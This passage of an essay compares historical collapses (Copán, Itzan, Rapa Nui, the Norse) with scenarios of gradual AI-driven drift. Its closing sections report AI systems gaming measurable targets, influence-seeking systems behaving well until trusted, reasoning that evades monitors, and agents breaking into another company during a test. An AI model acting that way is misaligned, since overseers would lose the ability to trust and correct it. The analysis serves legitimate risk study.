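The core also contains seven layers of clay that probably washed off the slopes in heavy rain. All seven lie beneath ash from the Ilopango volcano in El Salvador, which most likely erupted around 430. Copán's royal dynasty began in 427. On this evidence, the worst clearing and erosion happened before the kings Diamond blames, and trees increased while the city grew.

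Fedick (2010) welcomed the study in *The Maya Forest*, a commentary published with it, but warned about the limits of pollen evidence. As on Rapa Nui, the percentage of tree pollen does not show what percentage of the land was under trees. Wind can also carry pine pollen a long way, and orchards may look like forest in the pollen record. An earlier, shorter core from Petapilla had pointed to heavy clearing in the Late Classic, so even cores from the same place have led to opposite conclusions.

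The soil that Diamond describes over the valley-floor buildings is another difficulty, because it suggests that the slopes above them eroded. A pond mainly collects soil from the slopes directly above it, so the hills around Petapilla could have kept their trees while those nearer the city eroded. The pollen makes a treeless valley unlikely, but it doesn't rule out serious damage on some slopes.

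McNeil and colleagues suggest that the people of Copán may have deliberately protected trees. Late Classic builders used less stucco, and making the lime for it burned a lot of wood. An archaeologist quoted by Columbia Climate School's State of the Planet estimates that one square metre of plaster took 20 trees. But builders would also have used less stucco if, as the older theory holds, wood had run short. The pollen evidence makes deliberate protection the likelier explanation, but only if it represents the whole valley.

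Researchers also dispute how quickly Copán emptied. *Chronological Research at Copan* (Freter 2010) describes test excavations at 200 of the valley's 1,425 known sites, which produced 2,150 dates based on the water absorbed by obsidian. Freter concluded that people kept living in the countryside long after the kings had gone. Diamond accepts a slow decline and writes that about 15,000 people, just over half the peak population, were still there in 950. If the decline began around 850, the valley lost about 0.6 per cent of its people a year, which would have been hard to notice from one year to the next.

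The archaeologist Kam Manahan disagrees. He thinks the centre stood empty for up to a century before newcomers with different pottery and houses settled there. The end of royal power, at least, was hardly gradual. People burned buildings in the royal centre, and *Control, Collapse, and Resilience at Río Amarillo in the Copan Valley, Honduras* (2022) reports that a smaller centre 18 kilometres away, which probably helped feed the city, was burned and sacked too.

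### Decline without a local drought at Itzan

Itzan was a population centre in the south-west of the lowlands, where some archaeologists think the Maya collapse began. Gwinneth, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for highly variable land use but a stable climate*, studied mud from the lake beside it. They inferred population from traces of human faeces, fire from soot compounds, maize growing from carbon in leaf wax, and dryness from hydrogen in the same wax.

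The population traces peaked around 850 and then fell sharply. The hydrogen values show no drought at that time. They vary by only 22 parts per thousand over the whole record, compared with 55 at Lake Salpetén, 95 kilometres to the north-east. Gwinneth and colleagues think that nearby mountains kept the rain steadier at Itzan, and that the town may have declined because war and disrupted trade spread from places that had droughts.

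However, the samples are 50 to 100 years apart, so a drought as long as the 13-year one in Yucatán could fall between two of them. The record is good evidence against a century of severe drying at Itzan, but much weaker evidence against a short, severe drought.

It is also better evidence against drought than against damage by farmers. Fire and maize were at their highest around 50 CE, and for much of the Classic period people burned less even as their numbers grew. But maize briefly returned to its earlier peak around 850, just before the population fell. Farmers may have been putting more strain on the land by then, or simply feeding more people. Gwinneth and colleagues suggest that Classic farmers adopted more efficient methods either because they recognised that the soil was deteriorating or because there were more people to feed. In the second case, they need not have noticed any change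 in the soil.

### Signs that the Maya noticed

Many Maya construction projects dealt with familiar problems. Reservoirs and cisterns stored water for a dry season that lasts from about November to mid-May, so people would have needed them even if the climate had never changed. Terraces are better evidence that people had noticed erosion. The geographer B. L. Turner studied terraces in the Río Bec region in the early 1970s, when few scholars realised how intensively the Maya had farmed, according to the introduction to the Peabody Museum's *The Ancient Maya Response to Climate Change*. Managed woodland would be better evidence still, but pollen alone is rarely enough to show whether people protected a grove or just hadn't cut it down.

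*Modelling Resilience* (2026) reports that animal bones from the upper Belize River valley suggest people there coped with climate stress by managing their resources and eating a wide range of plants and animals. Like the Norse shift to eating seal, this is weak evidence that they recognised a trend.

Rites are evidence of what worried people. In 2009 the archaeologist Holley Moyes and colleagues reported a surge of cave rites in the Late Classic and interpreted them as appeals for rain. This is reasonable because many Maya associated caves with rain gods, although a larger population or a change in religious fashion could also have led to more rites. A surge is stronger evidence than a single ceremony because it suggests that people had become more anxious. But those who took part may have been responding only to that year's dry fields.

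The most direct statement is an inscription on bone from 763, from Comalcalco, a Maya city near the Gulf coast. It mentions drought and famine but does not compare them with earlier times. It is an exception to Diamond's rule that Maya inscriptions do not mention the weather, and it shows that at least one literate person thought a drought worth recording.

Tikal, in Guatemala, may be the best Maya example of a problem that people failed to perceive. *Molecular genetic and geochemical assays reveal severe contamination of drinking water reservoirs* reports that two of the city's largest reservoirs contained high levels of mercury, phosphate and cyanobacteria, which can produce deadly toxins. People would have noticed green scum on their drinking water, but they had no way to detect dissolved mercury. Drought could have made the reservoirs more dangerous just when people depended on them most,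 because there was less rain to dilute the pollution.

This evidence supports Diamond's charge against the rulers better than his remark about gradual drying. The Maya knew about drought, erosion and the need to store water. It is less certain that their kings could have done much more. A king could have built fewer monuments and stored more maize, but enough maize for two bad harvests would not have lasted through 13.

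### People who left and people who stayed

In *Questioning Collapse*, Patricia McAnany and Tomás Gallareta Negrón object to the word "collapse" because they think it presents a change of rulers and settlements as the death of a people. They argue that Maya people left cities and moved elsewhere, and that millions of their descendants live in the region today.

New finds support part of their case. *Maya Postclassic persistence in the Birds of Paradise Wetland Fields, Belize* describes a community that kept farming wetlands, fishing and gathering food while people abandoned nearby cities on higher ground. Such places are easy to overlook because wooden houses in a swamp leave far less to find than stone temples. Archaeologists may therefore have counted some people as lost who had moved to places nobody had yet searched.

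Their objection does not explain what happened in the southern cities. A few wetland villages cannot account for a population in the millions, and the Maya can have many descendants today even if many people died in the ninth century. Diamond's definition of collapse also covers the end of royal government and city life, however many people survived.

The number of people who left matters in judging what they knew. A family that moves away has recognised that life is better elsewhere, even if it blames a king or a god and has not noticed the climate getting drier. Farmers could also leave without anyone's agreement, so moving was easier than persuading rival kings to spare a forest or share their grain.

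## How the cautionary cases were chosen

Rapa Nui, Norse Greenland and the southern Maya cities are famous because they ended badly. To find out how often people miss a slow decline, historians would also have to study the declines that ended well, which are harder to find.

### What 18 collapses can show

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 societies go into slow decline and 80 of them notice. Eight of those 80 collapse, and so do ten of the 20 that don't notice. An author writes a book about the 18 societies that collapsed. She finds that ten of them, or 56 per cent, missed their decline, and concludes that people usually miss a slow decline, although only 20 per cent of the original 100 societies did.

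Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the outcome. It also prevents the author from learning whether noticing helped. The table compares the 100 societies with another invented group of 90 that would give her the same 18 collapses to write about.

| | Societies that notice | Of these, collapse | Societies that do not notice | Of these, collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 100 | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
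| Group of 90 | 40 | 8 (20%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |

A society that fails to notice is five times as likely to collapse in the group of 100, but noticing makes no difference in the group of 90. The author cannot tell from the collapses alone which group they came from, however carefully she studies them.

Early success also distorts the record, because a society that corrects its course in time leaves no ruins. Suppose that 40 of the 72 societies that noticed their decline and survived acted so early that no decline shows up in the pollen or the bones. Archaeologists could then find only 60 of the 100 declines. The societies themselves would have missed a third of those 60, instead of a fifth of all 100, and the societies that noticed would seem to have had a 20 per cent risk of collapse instead of 10. Some unnoticed declines must also have ended by luck, perhaps because the rains improved, and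 these are missing from the record too.

### Knowing the ending

Anyone who studies a collapse knows how it ended, which can change how the earlier evidence looks. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper) tested this on students in Israel. They read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read no ending. Four other groups each read an extra sentence giving a different ending, and three of the four endings were false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

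| Ending | Average estimate by students told no ending | Average estimate by students told this ending was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. The reported ending looked more likely every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also affected which facts seemed to matter. Students who believed that the British had won rated the importance of one statement, that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats, at 5.8 out of 7. Those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

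Warning the students barely helped. When Fischhoff asked others to answer as if they did not know the ending, the average effect of knowing it was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess what uninformed students had answered, it was 8.7. That last task is closest to the job of a historian, who has to work out what people in the past could have foreseen.

Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism", though psychologists now usually call it hindsight bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of his original 1975 experiments and two failures. The successful one, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. After one of the failed attempts, in 2025, the researchers concluded that the original result was hard to reproduce. Many experiments with other materials have found hindsight bias,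 so the effect is probably real even if the 1975 figures are unreliable.

On those figures, people who learn how something ended roughly double the odds they give that ending. Someone who would have given Rapa Nui's thinning forest a 20 per cent chance of ruin would say 33 per cent after learning that it disappeared. Some of that change may be justified, because a forest that disappeared was probably fragile. But the disappearance does not show what an islander could have known in 1400.

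Diamond's own questions illustrate the problem. In *Twilight at Easter*, he asks why the islanders cut down their trees "when the consequences would have been so obvious to them". In a passage quoted by Discover, he wonders whether people a hundred years from now will be as astonished by our blindness as we are by "the blindness of the Easter Islanders". Both questions start from the bare island that Roggeveen saw, but someone living there in 1400 could still see plenty of palms.

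Hindsight can also make people look wiser than they were. A historian who believes the Rapanui lived well until 1722 may see their rock gardens as a planned response to deforestation, while one who believes they starved may see the same gardens as a sign of desperation. The farmers may only have wanted to shelter their crops from the wind. One safeguard would be to have archaeologists interpret the evidence from before a certain date without knowing what happened next, but it would be hard to find any who did not already know about Rapa Nui.

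### Diamond's success cases

Diamond can fairly reply that he also studied successes. In his Stanford lecture *Ecological Collapses of Pre-industrial Societies*, Diamond (2000) named Japan, Java, Tonga and Tikopia as places where people had lived for thousands of years with no sign of collapse. *Collapse* has a chapter on three successes. The people of Tikopia turned most of their island into orchards and kept their numbers down. Farmers in highland New Guinea planted casuarina trees as wood became scarce. In Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, officials surveyed the woods and restricted who could cut timber.

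Overland, an Australian magazine, summarises the pattern Diamond found. Tikopia solved its problems from the bottom up and Japan from the top down, while societies got into trouble if they were too big for everyone to know the whole territory but had no single authority. In 2000 Diamond credited the archaeologist Patrick Kirch with a version of this idea. On a small island everyone can see what is happening, and on a large one a central ruler can impose limits, but a medium-sized island may have neither advantage.

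This is one of Diamond's few general claims about which societies would notice a decline. It does not explain Rapa Nui very well as a failure of perception, because a person on the highest summit can see the whole island. The lack of a common authority is a more likely problem there. The claim is also hard to test unless someone decides in advance what counts as a medium-sized island.

Diamond included three successes, which is better than none, but he chose them because they succeeded. In the group of 100, 82 societies survive, including ten that never noticed their decline. An author looking for successes would probably overlook those ten because they passed no forest laws and planted no trees. Her book would then include only successful societies that had noticed their decline.

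Evidence is also more likely to last if the society does, because a surviving government can keep its archives, while a collapsed society may leave only buildings and bones. If proof of awareness survives for half of the societies that avoid collapse and a tenth of those that don't, 36 of the 72 survivors that noticed the danger would leave proof, compared with perhaps one of the eight collapsed societies that noticed. A historian would then find evidence of awareness in only one of the 18 collapses, although almost half of those societies had seen the danger.

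The successful societies may also have had an easier task. Tikopia is a young volcanic island with fertile soil. Japan is wet, and volcanic ash and dust from the Asian mainland renew its soils, so trees grow back quickly. These advantages, which Diamond acknowledges, make it harder to credit their success to people noticing the problem in time, because the same rules might not have saved a forest on dry, cool Rapa Nui.

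### The Pacific comparison

Comparing many islands, chosen regardless of whether they kept their trees, avoids much of this problem. Diamond uses a Pacific study of this kind to defend the Rapanui against the charge of recklessness. In *Environmental predictors of pre-European deforestation on Pacific islands*, Rolett and Diamond (2004) scored 81 sites on 69 islands for how much forest had gone and how far useful introduced trees had replaced it.

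University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *UH Anthropologist Examines Deforestation Across the Pacific* explains why dry, cool, low, small and remote islands fared worst. Trees grow back slowly where it is dry or cool, and dry forests burn more easily. Low islands have no mountains to bring rain and catch dust, and no streams to carry nutrients to the lowlands. Small islands have fewer kinds of tree and fewer places too hard for people to reach. People on remote islands cannot trade or raid for what they lack.

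RNZ's *Deforestation played greater part in downfall of Easter Island culture* (2004) reports that Rapa Nui ranked third from the bottom of the 69 islands. The other two most vulnerable islands were Necker and Nihoa, in the Hawaiian chain. According to the university, all three were completely deforested. If so, the palms on Nihoa today would have to be regrowth.

Rolett and Diamond concluded that Rapa Nui's fragile environment mattered more than any lack of foresight among its people. But if the model already predicts almost complete deforestation, careful and reckless islanders would produce nearly the same result, because an island cannot lose more than all its trees. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the islanders were careful or reckless.

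The 81 sites are also not independent tests, because neighbouring islands have similar weather and their settlers often brought the same crops and customs from the same place. Atkinson, Coomber and colleagues repeated the comparison at 80 locations on 67 islands in *Cultural and Environmental Predictors of Pre-European Deforestation on Pacific Islands* (2016). They allowed for distance and shared ancestry, and added two cultural features. Only some of the environmental features still predicted what happened to the forest. How intensively people farmed also mattered, and there was some evidence that customs of land ownership affected whether useful trees replaced the forest.

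The land ownership result is interesting because a coordination failure should depend on who owns the trees. But it is only a hint, and it concerns replacement rather than the loss of the original forest. Neither study recorded whether anyone on the islands had noticed the forest shrinking.

### How many cases of overshoot hold up

Tainter had doubted since 1988 that societies would watch their resources run out and do nothing. His *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse* (2006) reviewed the cases in which scholars blamed a collapse on too many people or too much consumption. He had expected far more cases than he could cover, but found few, and he considered none confirmed. The table gives his main verdicts. Cahokia was a large Native American town near present-day St Louis.

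| Case | Tainter's verdict |
|---|---|
| Pitcairn and Henderson islands | Too small and poor to support people for long without trade; not collapses |
| Norse Greenland, the Anasazi and the Maya | Overshoot only in relation to rare, extreme climates |
| Rome and Cahokia | Deforestation did not cause the collapse |
| Third Dynasty of Ur and Abbasid Caliphate, both in Mesopotamia | Probably overshoot, but because rulers mismanaged farming |
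| Rapa Nui | Equivocal |

Tainter also accuses Diamond of choosing cases in which something bad had happened and for which he could construct a plausible environmental reason. Genocide in Rwanda, the abandonment of tiny islands and the end of Maya kingship have little else in common. Tainter remarks that if supply ships stopped reaching the International Space Station, future historians would not draw general lessons from what happened to the astronauts. The criticism is fair for Pitcairn and Henderson, although Diamond himself partly blames the end of settlement there on the loss of trade with a larger island, Mangareva.

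Tainter's count is low partly because he looked for collapses caused by overpopulation or mass consumption. This excludes cases in which rulers made farmers ruin their soil, such as Ur and the Abbasids, though these would be relevant to whether societies destroy their own resources. He was also defending a rival theory, that societies collapse when maintaining their complexity takes too many resources.

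Tainter also comes closest to discussing whether people noticed the problem in the cases of Ur and the Abbasids. He thinks that news of failing harvests either did not reach the government or reached it and had no effect. In Diamond's terms, the first would be a failure to perceive and the second a failure to try. For Ur, we cannot tell from the evidence which happened. For the Abbasids, Tainter reports that state revenue fell by 55 per cent between 788 and 915, and by 90 per cent in many districts within a lifetime. Tax officials must have noticed the loss, whether or not they knew what was wrong with the fields.

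Tainter argues that a lack of wood did not end statue carving on Rapa Nui. About 200 statues lie unfinished in the quarry and another 92 lie on the way to their platforms, which he takes as a sign that carving stopped suddenly. He finds it inconceivable that people would have kept ordering statues while the timber to move them was "visibly dwindling". This argument cannot count against Diamond's creeping normality explanation, because it assumes that the islanders could see the loss, and Diamond's explanation is that they could not.

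Other critics object to how writers compare collapses. The geographer Karl Butzer examined five Old World cases in a 2012 paper and concluded that collapse has several causes and is rarely abrupt. He thought that much of the alarmist writing that claims to draw on history was simplistic. In *Understanding Collapse* (2017), the archaeologist Guy Middleton argued that what collapses is usually a state, not a whole civilisation or people. If he is right, a list that mixes fallen governments with vanished populations is a poor basis for calculating any percentage.

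The historian Dagomar Degroot and his colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2021 that research on climate and past societies suffers from many biases. They described five ways in which people survived, and sometimes prospered, as their climate changed. This is a useful correction to a literature full of disasters, but neither their examples nor Diamond's can show how common survival or collapse was.

### Larger samples

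Two recent studies used much larger samples. In one, published in 2023, Marten Scheffer, Luke Kemp and colleagues analysed hundreds of premodern states. They used a method that biologists use to study the risk of death at different ages, and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off.

The rise suggests that something harmful builds up as states age. Scheffer's team mentions environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich an elite as possible causes. Any of these might creep up unnoticed, but people can also watch inequality grow for generations and fail to stop it. The end of a state also differs from the collapses Diamond describes, since a conqueror can replace a government while farmers carry on much as before.

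The levelling-off is harder to interpret, because weak states fall first. Suppose that half of all states face a 1 per cent risk of ending each year and the other half 0.2 per cent, and that neither risk changes. The average risk starts at 0.6 per cent. After 200 years most of the weak states have gone, and the average among the survivors is 0.33 per cent, although no state has become safer. The average could therefore stay flat while the risk within each state is still rising.

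In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Philip Riris and colleagues used radiocarbon dates from 16 regions, covering 30,000 years, to identify periods when populations fell. Populations that had suffered frequent downturns were better at withstanding and recovering from later ones. Farmers and herders were more vulnerable to downturns but more resilient overall.

One explanation is that people learned from each crisis. They would have had more chance to learn from repeated shocks than from a single decline too slow to notice, so the finding may not apply to the loss of a forest. Selection may also explain part of the finding. A population has to survive its first downturn to have a second, so those with the most downturns are bound to include many that were good at recovering. Radiocarbon dates can also suggest rises and falls that never happened, as they did on Rapa Nui.

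Neither study can show whether people noticed a decline, because Scheffer's team used the dates when states began and ended, and Riris's team used the number of dated remains. A population that foresaw trouble and stored food could leave the same curve as one that recovered because the rains returned.

To measure how often people notice a slow decline, researchers would need a list of slow declines chosen without regard to how each one ended. They would also need dated evidence of what people in each society knew before the outcome was clear, such as a rule that mentioned the loss. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so for most of the 30,000 years that Riris and his colleagues studied, nobody could have left a written record that a forest was shrinking.

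## What the cases can say about unnoticed drift caused by AI

Historians know that Rapa Nui lost its forest, but they have almost no record of what people thought while it was disappearing. Nobody knows where AI will lead, and people write down what they think about it every day, so hindsight is less of a problem. But warnings about AI-driven drift are forecasts, and old collapses can at most make them more or less plausible.

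### Where the warning comes from

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, set out an early version, though he says that none of its concerns was new. He starts from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A police force can count reported crimes, but it is much harder to count crimes that never happened. Machine learning tries out a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it favours goals with a score. Christiano expects this to go wrong in stages:

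1. Companies and governments give AI systems measurable targets that stand in for what they really want, such as profit for value to customers.
2. The systems find ways to meet the targets without serving the purpose. Complaints to the police fall because the system suppresses them.
3. For a while, people recognise such problems and correct the targets.
4. The systems become too complicated for people to correct unaided. People use more AI for the corrections, and it too pursues something measurable.
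5. Human intentions lose their influence on where society is going.

Christiano thinks there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". People really would be getting richer for some time, and well-informed people could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong.

He also describes a more sudden danger, that some AI systems may seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that helps them gain it. They could stop behaving well once society depended on them too heavily to recover from a widespread failure. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning. The Norse seal hunters were in a similar position, since they could learn little from years of successful hunts about what a failed one would do.

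The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses weaken society until a further shock brings it down. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor, and to a frog in slowly heated water, although healthy frogs tend to jump out. Her diagram zigzags because society partly recovers from some harms while its overall condition gets worse. This is close to Diamond's slow trend hidden by large ups and downs.

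In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues named the process "gradual disempowerment". Their paper for the machine learning conference ICML, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people control institutions partly through votes and purchases, and partly because institutions need human workers. AI could weaken both kinds of control.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If, 30 years later, taxes on wages supply only 20 per cent of revenue and automated firms supply the rest, the same strike would be only a nuisance. Nobody would have lost the vote or the right to strike, and the share of revenue from wages would have fallen by only 2 percentage points a year.

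### Failing to notice, to agree or to keep control

These writers describe three different failures, often in the same scenario. The table sets them beside the older cases.

| Failure | How it might happen with AI | Nearest older case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | Targets keep improving while the things they stand for get worse | Icelandic assessors check the weight of the sheep while the soil erodes |
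| People notice but cannot agree to stop | A country that slows down falls behind its rivals | Clans share a forest and each gains by felling |
| People notice after losing the means to act | Leaders give orders and the automated institutions ignore them | Norse Greenlanders depend on ships from Norway that stop coming |

Christiano's scenario is only partly about failing to notice. He expects many people to sense vaguely that something has gone wrong, and reform movements to press for the wrong changes. He also expects some states to "put on the brakes" and fall behind economically and militarily. The government of such a state could understand the danger perfectly and still give up its caution. If a cautious country and its rivals start with economies of equal size, and it grows by 3 per cent a year while they grow by 10, its economy will be about half the size of theirs after ten years.

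Kasirzadeh's imagined world of 2040 also contains people who notice, for much of the story, that conditions are worsening. Citizens resist surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. Security breaches that once looked isolated come to form a recognisable pattern.

Diamond's last palm illustrates a failure to notice change, but most of what Christiano and Kasirzadeh describe is closer to his example of a chief who would lose his position if he refused to fell trees. If they are right, the Rapa Nui story that readers remember best is the wrong precedent for AI.

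### Writers who borrow from past collapses, and their critics

Some writers apply the Easter Island story to AI. You On AI's *The Easter Island Collapse*, an entry in an online guide to AI, repeats the claim that the islanders felled every tree and then suffered a catastrophic population collapse. A lesson about AI that depends on a severe crash before European contact loses its main factual support, because the genomes of 15 Rapanui make such a crash very unlikely.

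Others use more general comparisons. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *On visions of a good future for humanity*, raises the possibility of an AI takeover that is "gradual and initially almost imperceptible" and cites the experiment with slowly heated water. Another, *Precedents for the unprecedented*, gives historical precedents for each of thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong. Such examples can show that a danger is not pure fantasy, but history is long enough that anyone who starts with thirteen dangers and looks for a match for each will probably find thirteen. Tainter made much the same complaint about Diamond's choice of cases.

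Luke Kemp studies both societal collapse and existential risk. In Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile in Noema Magazine, he objects to "cherry-picked" case studies, often of islands or isolated communities, because they are poor analogues for the modern world. He prefers his own dataset of 300 states over five thousand years. Wismayer adds that Diamond's account of Rapa Nui has been "debunked", which is a fair description of Diamond's claim that the population crashed, but not of his claim that the island lost its forest.

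Kemp also warns of a "Silicon Goliath", in which algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom. In his account, rulers gain power when they control resources that are easy to seize, when they can monopolise weapons, and when people have nowhere to escape to. Their subjects usually know they are being ruled. His history therefore supports a warning about losing the means to resist much more than one about unnoticed drift. His emphasis on escape also makes the islands somewhat relevant again, because people cannot leave a world economy any more easily than the Rapanui could leave their island.

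In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team for treating people as onlookers. He argues that the feedback loops in these scenarios only make matters worse, whereas people in real societies also interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers more recently went on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could set off a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

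He is right that a whole society is unlikely to miss such a change. But the machine-breakers noticed the machines and still lost, as he partly concedes when he calls their direct impact "often short-lived". His examples are therefore much stronger evidence against unnoticed drift than against a failure to agree or to keep control. They are also examples of open revolt, which historians find easily, so his list would leave out people who quietly got used to a machine.

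A worker who finds a power loom in her workshop also has something specific to object to. But the drift Kulveit's team describes would happen through thousands of separate decisions, many of them convenient for the people affected. Jedlička uses the past only as a guide to what might happen, and that caution should apply to the Luddites as well as Rapa Nui.

Some people also question whether a gradual loss of power must be bad. In a comment on the forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, 2025), Matthew Barnett points out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and that people generally do not regret this. The comparison shows that a group can lose relative power while most people gain. An aristocrat of 1750 would have refused the whole change if someone had offered it to him at once, but most of his tenants might have accepted it. The comparison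 is less comforting if AI takes over from everyone, because only the AI systems would then be in the tenants' position.

### Months instead of generations

Diamond's explanation depends on people dying over the course of the change. As Sketchplanations' *Who cut down the last tree* summarises it, the islanders who remembered the great trees were old or long dead. But when a change takes only a few years, almost everyone who saw it begin is still alive at the end.

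Christiano's "slow-rolling" catastrophe may not be slow by this standard. In the discussion below his essay, he says the period he describes could look quite brief to an onlooker, and gives 2048 to 2049 as an example. Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, goes further in the same discussion. He thinks such a half-controlled world would be unstable, because people with fairly well-behaved AI would quickly use it to fix the rest, and people without it would soon lose control altogether. If Shulman is right, people would have little time to get used to the changes.

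The part of Diamond's argument that could still apply is habituation within one lifetime, as with his friends in Montana who compared each summer with the previous few. A simple way to express this is

felt change = speed of change × age of the reference point

The reference point is the past state that a person unthinkingly treats as normal. The table compares a forest that disappears at a steady rate over 400 years with an invented office that hands 2 per cent of its decisions to AI each month.

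| | Speed | Age of reference point | Felt change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 0.25 points a year | 25 years | About 6 points | 25 points after a century |
| Office | 2 points a month | 3 months | 6 points | 48 points after two years |

A fast change can therefore feel as small as a slow one if people adjust their idea of normal quickly enough. But three months is a very short time to remember. If the office workers compare their jobs now with their jobs two years ago, they will feel the full 48-point change. Unlike an islander in 1600, who had no way to ask anyone about 1300, they can also check old emails or ask a colleague who has been on leave.

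Staff turnover could shorten an organisation's memory even while its former employees are alive. If a fifth of the staff leave and are replaced each year, about half will be new after three years. The newcomers would be like the fisheries scientists Daniel Pauly described, who took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. A junior analyst who has only checked an AI system's work, and never done the analysis herself, may not know what her predecessors could do. The baseline could plausibly shift this way within a few years, but only if nobody keeps the earlier staff's knowledge.

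### Good records of the wrong thing

AI is far better documented than Rapa Nui, Greenland or the Maya cities. Researchers publish test results, companies report on their models, and journalists follow both. This is a strong reason to doubt that the spread of AI itself could go unnoticed.

Records help only if they cover what matters. Maya scribes wrote mostly about kings and planets. The Icelandic quotas are an even closer parallel to Christiano's argument, since the sheep could stay fat while the soil eroded. Nobody was careless or deceived. The sheep's fatness was a sensible measure, but it didn't show the soil loss that would eventually matter most.

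Unnoticed drift caused by AI could occur in a hospital that tracks how often its diagnostic system is right, but not how often its doctors could still spot a mistake. The system's accuracy could rise every year while the doctors' ability to spot mistakes fell. Better records of accuracy would make the hospital more confident without revealing the decline.

It also matters whether the people who read the records can act on them. Abbasid tax officials must have known that revenue was falling, but knowing this did not restore the fields. With AI, the people who see the most are often employees who cannot decide what their company does, and no company can decide for its competitors. Voters could in principle bind all the companies, but they know less about the work inside them.

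### Reversing course

The Rapanui could not have replaced their slow-growing palms quickly even if all the clans had agreed. People can switch off a computer in seconds, so AI-driven drift looks much easier to reverse.

Doing without AI would be difficult. An organisation that has dismissed its experienced staff needs years to train new ones, and by then few people may be left to teach them. Christiano expects that reducing dependence on fragile automated systems would take a large, expensive effort. The Greenland Norse faced this kind of problem when they came to rely on the spring seal hunt, because they could have gone back to eating more beef and milk only if their farms could still produce them.

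Differences between countries could make it easier to reverse drift caused by AI. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in the European Union, China and the United States because their laws and institutions differ. If so, slower countries would keep skills that others had lost, and people elsewhere could see what life with less AI was like. Similarly, a family at Rano Raraku in 1500 could walk to Rano Aroi and see a thick palm forest. Both advantages would disappear if competition forced every country to adopt AI at the same speed.

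### When the change affects the means of noticing

The biggest difference from the old cases is that AI may change the tools and institutions people would use to notice a problem with it, whereas felling palms did not make the islanders worse at counting palms.

Christiano gives legislation as an example. If lawmakers use AI to draft laws that appear to address people's problems, the system may become good at producing convincing stories about where the world is heading. Ordinary propaganda also produces such stories, but people could come to rely on AI both to write and to check them. He also thinks that any defence against influence-seeking systems would have to be automated once those systems could outthink people, and that the defence could then become influence-seeking too.

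One reply is that failures would become obvious long before this. A commenter below Christiano's essay imagines a city that lets AI run its traffic lights and change how people report crime. Early versions would cheat clumsily, people would notice, and mistrust after several big failures would slow adoption. This argument is persuasive for failures that visibly hurt someone. But each correction removes the clumsy forms of cheating and leaves those that nobody has spotted. The real disagreement is over whether the remaining forms are harmless. Past collapses cannot settle it because soil and trees, unlike AI systems, do not adapt to being monitored.

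For the same reason, the old cases may make people too confident that they would notice drift caused by AI. Someone who concludes from Iceland or Mesopotamia that people usually notice their problems is relying on cases where the evidence was easy to see.

### What happened in 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude "led" less than 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August, under human supervision. That is an average rise of at least 4 percentage points a month. If individual months varied by about 5 points around a steady trend, the formula used for Diamond's warming climate gives an even chance of detecting the rise after about four monthly readings. Random variation could not have obscured a change like this for long if someone was recording the figures.

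AI companies and their employees also showed signs of alarm. More than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its training in August, the month after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Researchers have found no comparable record of people on Rapa Nui pausing their tree felling and explaining why.

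These pauses are evidence that some of the people in charge recognised a danger, but poor evidence that anyone had solved the coordination problem, because each company chose its own pause and no binding agreement held its rivals to the same terms. The pauses also concerned particular risks from powerful models, and an executive can worry about agents that break into computers without worrying that people are slowly giving up decisions to AI.

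Other evidence suggests that noticing is getting harder. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The test can show that the best models have reached the top of the scale, but not how far beyond it they are. New, longer tasks could fix this, at least until models exceed the range of those too.

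OpenAI has reported that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor. To catch bad intentions early, developers read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, so this weakens one of their main ways of noticing trouble. Anthropic's figures also have a weakness, because the company used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. There is no sign that the ratings were wrong, but they make the company's measure of its reliance on AI depend on that same AI.

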